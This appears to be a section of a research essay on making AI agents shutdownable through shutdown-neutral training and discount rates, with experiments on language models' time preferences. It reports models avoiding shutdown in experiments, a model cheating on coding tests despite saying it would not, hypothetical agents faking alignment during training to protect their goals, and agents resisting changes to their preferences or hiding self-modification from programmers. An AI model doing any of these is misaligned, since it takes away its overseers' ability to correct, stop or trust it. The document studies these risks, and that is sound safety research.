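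"No preference" here means that the agent sometimes chooses one option and sometimes the other, and still does so if one of them gets slightly better. This isn't the same as valuing the two equally. For example, a person who can't decide between pistachio and mint ice cream might still be undecided after someone adds chocolate chips to the mint.

Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, makes an agent maximise expected utility while ignoring the probability of each run length. The agent acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it will be shut down.

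Suppose an agent is summarising a legal case. There is a 65% chance that it will be shut down early and its summary will score 3, and a 35% chance that it will be shut down late and its summary will score 9. Its expected score is 5.1. By spending some effort on delaying shutdown, it can raise the chance of late shutdown to 75%, but its work suffers and the scores fall to 1 and 7. The expected score is now 5.5, so an ordinary agent makes the effort. A POST agent compares 1 with 3 and 7 with 9, and it doesn't try to delay shutdown because doing so lowers its score in both cases.

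A discounting agent would also leave it alone if it weighted a reward at the end of the long run at less than 81% of a reward at the end of the short one. That threshold would drop to 5% if the scores for the long run were 90 and 88 instead of 9 and 7, whereas the POST agent would make the same choice whatever the stakes.

POST doesn't limit how far ahead an agent plans, so a POST agent with bad goals could still work towards them for decades. The protection is that people can notice this and shut the agent down. A POST agent might still avoid shutdown when it gives up nothing by doing so, and no discount rate deters that either.

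### Training agents to be neutral

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method in which an agent repeats a task and gets less reward when it keeps choosing the same length of run. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it does best by choosing a length at random and then doing the task as well as possible. The paper tests this method on simple agents that collect coins in small grids.

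*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural-network agents and language models. On new grids, the neural-network agents scored 11% to 17% higher than agents with ordinary rewards, measured relative to the best possible score for each length of run. The researchers think the random choices reduced overfitting.

In October 2026, the researchers reran the language-model experiments with larger models, because the order of the options had influenced some of the earlier results. They trained the four models on choices between runs of known length, then tested them on problems like the legal summary, where the model could accept lower scores for a better chance of a long run. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model did so, including on a second test where the expected gain was small.

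| Model | Ordinary training | POST training | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, POST training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

POST training made all four models less willing to give something up to delay their shutdown, but on the main test each still did so in most of its answers. The models almost always rejected options that lowered their expected score, so the training didn't just make them more random. These are small models answering questions about imaginary shutdowns, so the results are early evidence that the training can generalise, but not evidence that it would restrain a capable agent.

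Thorstad, who criticised the power-seeking theorems, also doubts that such methods are worthwhile. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance. In the legal example, the POST agent's choice loses its user 0.4 points on average. The tests by Cullen and colleagues wouldn't count this as a loss of usefulness, because they only compare runs of the same length.

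Whether the tax is justified depends on how strongly agents would resist shutdown without it. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 were working through maths problems when they were told that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown. They avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When another group told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. Newer models have replaced all of these, and nothing serious was at stake in the task, so the experiment is weak evidence for or against resistance in dangerous situations.

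Thorstad also points out that an agent can prefer to carry on and still stop when someone asks. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but it drops them when he tells it to.

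## Can an agent be trained to have such a rate, and would it keep it?

Designers who have chosen a discount rate still have to train the agent to have it. Setting the discount factor, γ, in reinforcement learning may not be enough, because γ is a parameter of the training algorithm, and the trained system may end up with a different time preference or with no stable one.

### What γ does during training

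Many algorithms let an agent act and then make each action more or less likely according to the rewards that followed. The credit for an action is the discounted sum of those rewards. Suppose an action earns nothing at first but leads to a reward of 10 five steps later. Its credit is 5.9 if γ is 0.9, 0.3 if γ is 0.5, and nothing if γ is 0. So γ determines which habits training strengthens. When training ends, the algorithm stops running, and the network it leaves behind need not contain any γ. (An agent that plans with an explicit γ each time it acts is different, because its designers can set that number directly.)

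Developers usually train language models with γ = 1, which means no discounting. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward often comes only at the end. At γ = 0.99 per token, the first token of a 1,000-token answer would get about 0.004% of the credit for the result. GRPO, a common algorithm for training models to reason, normally gives every token in an answer the same credit. Without discounting, the training horizon depends on where the episode ends, which may be after one answer or after a long task. A lower γ would teach the model to reach its reward in fewer tokens, which has little to do with how much weight it gives to outcomes a year away.

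A model may care about what happens after an episode even if its training rewards only what happens during it. *Non-myopia stories*, a forum post, collects reasons for this, using an imaginary AI that gets a reward each evening for the stamps it collected that day. The AI might want stamps only today, or it might want stamps forever. As long as no sacrifice today would bring in more stamps later, both versions collect the same number and get the same reward. Training might even favour the version that wants stamps forever, because "maximise stamps" is a simpler goal than "maximise stamps until 11:59 pm today."

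A model trained on human writing might also imitate a person with long-term plans. If human judges reward a model for a new software feature because they expect it to attract users, the model may learn to predict and pursue user growth that would come long after the episode ends.

In another of the post's scenarios, long-term goals increase the reward during training. Suppose the AI wants only blue stamps. It passes up other colours, so it gets a low reward and training changes it. If it also cared about blue stamps in the future, it would have a reason to collect every colour for now, to protect its goal from further changes. Training could therefore increase its reward by making it more far-sighted, without correcting its preference for blue stamps.

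The post argues that these outcomes could happen but doesn't estimate how often they would. One commenter thought simplicity was the most likely route. Another doubted that such training would produce a stamp maximiser at all, and expected it to produce a collection of behaviours that had led to stamps in the past. A third replied that an agent that plans can adapt before its old habits fail, so training should favour planners. If the second commenter is right about a given system, that system may not have a discount rate in any useful sense.

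### An experiment with γ = 0

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether setting the discount factor γ to 0 reliably produces short-sighted behaviour. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting adds 0.5 to its current reward, while cooperating adds 1 to its next reward. Always defecting earns −0.5 per step, and always cooperating earns 0. A planner would cooperate if γ were above 0.5, and a fully myopic agent would always defect.

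With an ordinary learning algorithm at γ = 0, the agents almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each agent still learned with γ = 0, but in large populations the agents often learned to cooperate. Cooperators were doing better by the time population-based training compared the agents, so it copied them. Larger populations and more frequent copying both strengthened the effect.

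Some agents learned to cooperate even when the copying happened after every step. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated a step ago too, so its current reward tends to be higher. The same correlation can mislead an algorithm with no outer process. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, again with γ = 0.

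The experiment shows that γ = 0 doesn't guarantee myopia, but not how often large models become far-sighted, because the researchers built this tiny environment to contain a long-term incentive. They also simulated a news recommender, where population-based training changed users' interests faster than ordinary training did and, above 60% accuracy, changed them more at the same accuracy. *Non-myopia stories* points out that engineers who adjust their settings and keep the best model are running a weak version of the same outer process.

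### How patient do language models say they are?

If γ doesn't settle a model's time preference, researchers can try to measure that preference by asking the model to choose between money now and more money later. *LLM economicus?* (2024) did this with sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. It fitted hyperbolic curves to the answers and found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do.

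In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum a model valued as much as $1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with capability and the exponential fit got worse. This trend excludes models without consistent discount curves, which the paper left out of its main analysis.

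A stable curve has been hard to find in other experiments. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the extra money for waiting. Most models, including several that reason before answering, didn't show the expected increase in waiting when it paid more. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt told them to favour the future. The researchers treat this as useful flexibility for an assistant, but a safety limit should not be so easy to change.

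Two studies from 2026 used the Kirby questionnaire, a standard human test made up of 27 choices, such as $54 today or $55 in 117 days. Its scoring gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) and estimates k from the answers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found values of k below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. Reasoning step by step made a small Qwen model less patient and a model twice its size more patient.

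In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave the questionnaire to seven newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Without pressure, the models' median values of k ranged from 0.0003 to 0.006. In a new conversation, telling the models they were under pressure raised k by a factor of 2.8 on average. When the same sentence came after the model had already answered the questions once, k rose by a factor of 12.6. Ozer and Nti suggest that a model takes the repeated question as a request for a different answer.

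| Respondent | k (per day) | Delay that halves a reward's value | Weight after half a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient of the seven models | 0.0003 | 9 years | 95% |
| Least patient of the seven models | 0.006 | 167 days | 48% |
| People | 0.013 | 77 days | 30% |
| Least patient model, if k rose by a factor of 12.6 | 0.076 | 13 days | 7% |

None of these preferences would deter a slow takeover with a very large payoff. Even at k = 0.25, the steepest discounting the questionnaire can record, a reward half a year away keeps 2% of its value. Deterring the paperclip AI considered earlier would require reducing that to less than 10⁻³⁰ of its value.

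The questions also may not measure the model's own preference. *EconEvals* (2025) asks models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a later sum, and converts their answers into an annual interest rate. A sensible assistant with no time preference of its own would still consider what the user could earn by investing the $100. Models whose answers fit a hyperbolic discount curve might also be imitating people, whose choices often fit the same curve.

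### Do the answers predict what models do?

A model's answers about money would matter more for safety if they predicted how it acts. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models gave the answer with the highest estimated utility to over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But these questions were also hypothetical, and they weren't about delay.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether 30 models could apply a deadline. Each model chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. In the main test, the deadline was one to five years away, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. Only leading commercial models, such as Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. A model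 that fails this test may have a measured k but be unable to use it in planning.

Research on other preferences gives more reason for doubt. Ozer and Nti asked models whether they would take improper shortcuts at work, then gave five of them coding tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas but cheated in 103 of 120 coding tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also rejected every shortcut but never cheated, so the answers didn't show which of these three models would cheat. The study didn't test whether k predicted cheating.

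*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared three open models' answers to standard questions with how they played games about shared resources. The answers didn't consistently predict their play, although a model of behaviour fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. The questions covered money, fairness and the environment, so this is only indirect evidence about time preference.

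Their method could still help measure it. They estimate a discount factor from an agent's actions and, separately, the probability that it looks only one step ahead. An agent that neglects the next round may not care about it or may have failed to think about it, and better reasoning would fix only the second problem. A developer who mistook poor planning for impatience might wrongly expect the next model to have the same limit.

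### Could developers install a rate?

The most similar success is in training risk aversion. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) trained an open model to pick investments with a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched that target. Developers could try the same with a discount rate by writing down the discount curve they want, generating choices that follow it and training the model on them.

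But this would mostly show that a model can learn to answer questions in a certain way. Buchanan and Foster had their models choose from a short menu by answering with a single token. Among the twelve models whose existing preferences they measured, adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. An agent at work has no menu with dates and amounts. It would have to notice that a plan's benefits arrive in March, estimate how large they are, and apply the rate it learned from questions about money. The earlier experiments on risk aversion, in which caution at low stakes carried over only partly to enormous ones, suggest that an agent might not do this reliably.

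Developers can also change a model's internal activity while it runs. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a direction in Qwen3-4B's activity associated with long and short time horizons. Pushing the activity one way along it made the model favour long-term options, multiplying their relative odds by about 3.4, and pushing the other way made it favour short-term ones. Stronger pushes made its writing worse. This method can make a model more or less patient, but it doesn't set a specific rate, such as 0.1 a day, and the researchers left tests on agents for later work.

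### Why an exponential discounter would keep its rate

If training produces an agent that discounts exponentially at a fixed rate, the agent's own preferences give it no reason to change that rate, even if it can modify itself.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 will have to choose, at the next step, between 10 immediately and 15 one step later. These are now worth 5 and 3.75 to it, so it prefers the 10. At the next step they will be worth 10 and 7.5, so it will still take the 10. If it first raised its γ to 0.9, its later self would value the 15 at 13.5 and wait for it. By the agent's present standard, the change would lose it 1.25. Because impatience is part of what the agent wants, it would judge a more patient successor's choices to be worse.

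For the same reason, the agent may resist when designers try to change its rate. This would complicate EulersApprentice's plan to lengthen a prototype's half-life over time. The agent in the example would give up as much as 1.25 to prevent such a change, and it could have a similar reason to oppose a lower γ. It would care much less about a change in the distant future. If the choice between 10 and 15 came ten steps from now, it would give up only about 0.002 to protect its rate until then.

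Outside incentives could still give the agent a reason to change, for instance if people offered more work to patient agents and the extra reward came soon enough. Only the preference is stable, so an agent with a modelled hazard can start planning further ahead without changing its preferences, because it has become harder to stop.

### Agents that disagree with their later selves

Stability is much harder for other discount curves. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, credit the economist Robert Strotz with showing in 1955 that if the weight on a reward depends only on its delay, only exponential discounting keeps an agent's plans consistent. They extend this to agents whose discounting changes with age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at date t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when there is a number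 αₖ for each age such that

d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t)

for all dates t from k onwards. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which plan is best. But if the ratio between the weights on two dates changes, there is a pair of rewards on those dates whose order will change too. When weights depend only on delay, the condition forces them to fall by the same proportion at each step, which gives γᵗ.

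A fixed retirement date passes this test, but a moving window fails it, sometimes badly. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. If the agent only ever considers the current step and the next, it always prefers to wait one more step, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 waits twice and takes the 3/4. Small inconsistencies do less damage. They prove that the loss is limited by how much the weights change from step to step, so an almost exponential rate would be good enough.

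The agent described earlier that restarts a hyperbolic curve at every moment also fails the test. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give the example of an agent that weights a reward t days away by 1/(1+t). On Tuesday it must choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it prefers the 30, which has a discounted value of 10, to the 16, which has a discounted value of 8. On Tuesday it takes the 16, because the discounted value of the 30 is only 15.

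An agent that foresees the problem can treat its later selves as opponents in a game and choose the best plan that they will actually carry out. In the waiting example, this gets the two-step agent a reward of 1/2 or 2/3, which is better than nothing. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an advanced AI might also bind its later self, for example by reducing that self's resources, information or intelligence. Or it could rewrite its preferences so that m days after the change, it weights a reward t days away by

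1/(1 + t + m).

On Tuesday, the two rewards are then worth 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, as they were on Monday, and the agent waits.

This repair makes the agent consistent, but it weakens the safety claim because the agent becomes steadily more patient. On the day of the change, a one-day delay halves a reward's value. A year later, it takes a 366-day delay to halve it. The falling hazard estimate earlier also made the agent more patient, but this time the agent hasn't learned anything about its chances of survival.

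Miller and Yampolskiy also say that an AI might put off the repair because it lacks the ability or wants to hide from its programmers that it can modify itself. They advise programmers to choose time-consistent preferences if they can, and warn that preferences that emerge unpredictably will probably be inconsistent. The hyperbolic answers that Mazeika and colleagues collected fit this warning. But a language model answering a questionnaire isn't carrying out a plan, so its answers don't show whether it would notice the conflict or try to resolve it.

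In the same study, larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had changed, especially their strongest preferences. If these ratings carried over to behaviour, a capable model might resist changes to any time preference it had acquired in training, including one its developers hadn't intended.

### When the past is worth more than the present

Even a consistent agent can behave strangely if it measures its discount from a fixed starting date. Stuart Armstrong's *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* describes a time-travel problem in which the past becomes so valuable to the agent that it searches for a way to travel back. Its earlier self would approve of the search, so the agent has no internal conflict that might lead it to stop.

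One commenter thought the chance of useful time travel was hundreds of orders of magnitude below Armstrong's illustrative 0.1%. Armstrong answered that exponential discounting would eventually make up for any such difference. Discounting at 10% a year makes up for a hundred orders of magnitude in about 2,200 years, and discounting at 90% a second does so in 100 seconds. The problem therefore arises sooner if designers choose a higher rate for safety.

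Another commenter replied that an enormous prize doesn't by itself justify an hour of physics research, since that hour may barely raise the chance of a discovery. This is a fair objection to the claim that the agent would start searching at once. But the relative value of the past keeps growing, so even a tiny increase in the chance of success could eventually make the research worthwhile.

Armstrong acknowledges a loophole in his remedy of regularly reducing the weight on the past. Before the next correction, the agent could build other agents to research time travel and bring resources back to the present, which it still values fully. He suggests limiting how much utility the agent can get at any one time, which would make this plan less rewarding.

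A modelled hazard avoids this problem. It works through probabilities, which can't be greater than 1, so it gives no past reward extra weight. Armstrong prefers agents that don't discount and instead get similar effects from facts about the future. He proposes the correction for designs that need a discount factor for practical reasons, such as keeping infinite sums finite.

### Would competition favour patient agents?

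Even if impatient agents kept their discount rates, patient agents might replace them. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, which grow by 20% a year when reinvested. A patient agent that reinvests everything has 38 times its starting resources after 20 years. An agent that discounts at more than 0.18 a year spends everything at once and has nothing left to invest. Companies might also prefer patient agents for research or construction, where the best choices take years to produce results. On this argument, impatient agents would survive only if they never had to compete.

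The reply is that AI agents don't normally keep what they earn or decide how many copies of themselves to run. Companies make those decisions, and they care about results, which don't always require a patient agent. A patient company can reward an impatient agent today for work that won't produce results for ten years, as MONA does by using an overseer's approval as the reward. For tasks with quick results, a patient agent may have no advantage. Governments could also require the same limit of every developer, so that no company would lose customers by following it.

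This reply is weakest where nobody can judge long-term work in advance. A company that waits for the results and copies the agents with the best record selects for patience, even if it doesn't mean to, much as population-based training did in the prisoner's dilemma. Competing companies would find this practice hard to give up if it produced better agents.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove such selection by moving their learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited the next learner to arrive. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation almost to its level under ordinary training, although cooperation stayed as high as 20% in some small populations with very frequent copying. The method didn't work well in the simulated news recommender. A company would find it even harder to separate its agents from the long-term results of their work,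 since it is often paying for those results.
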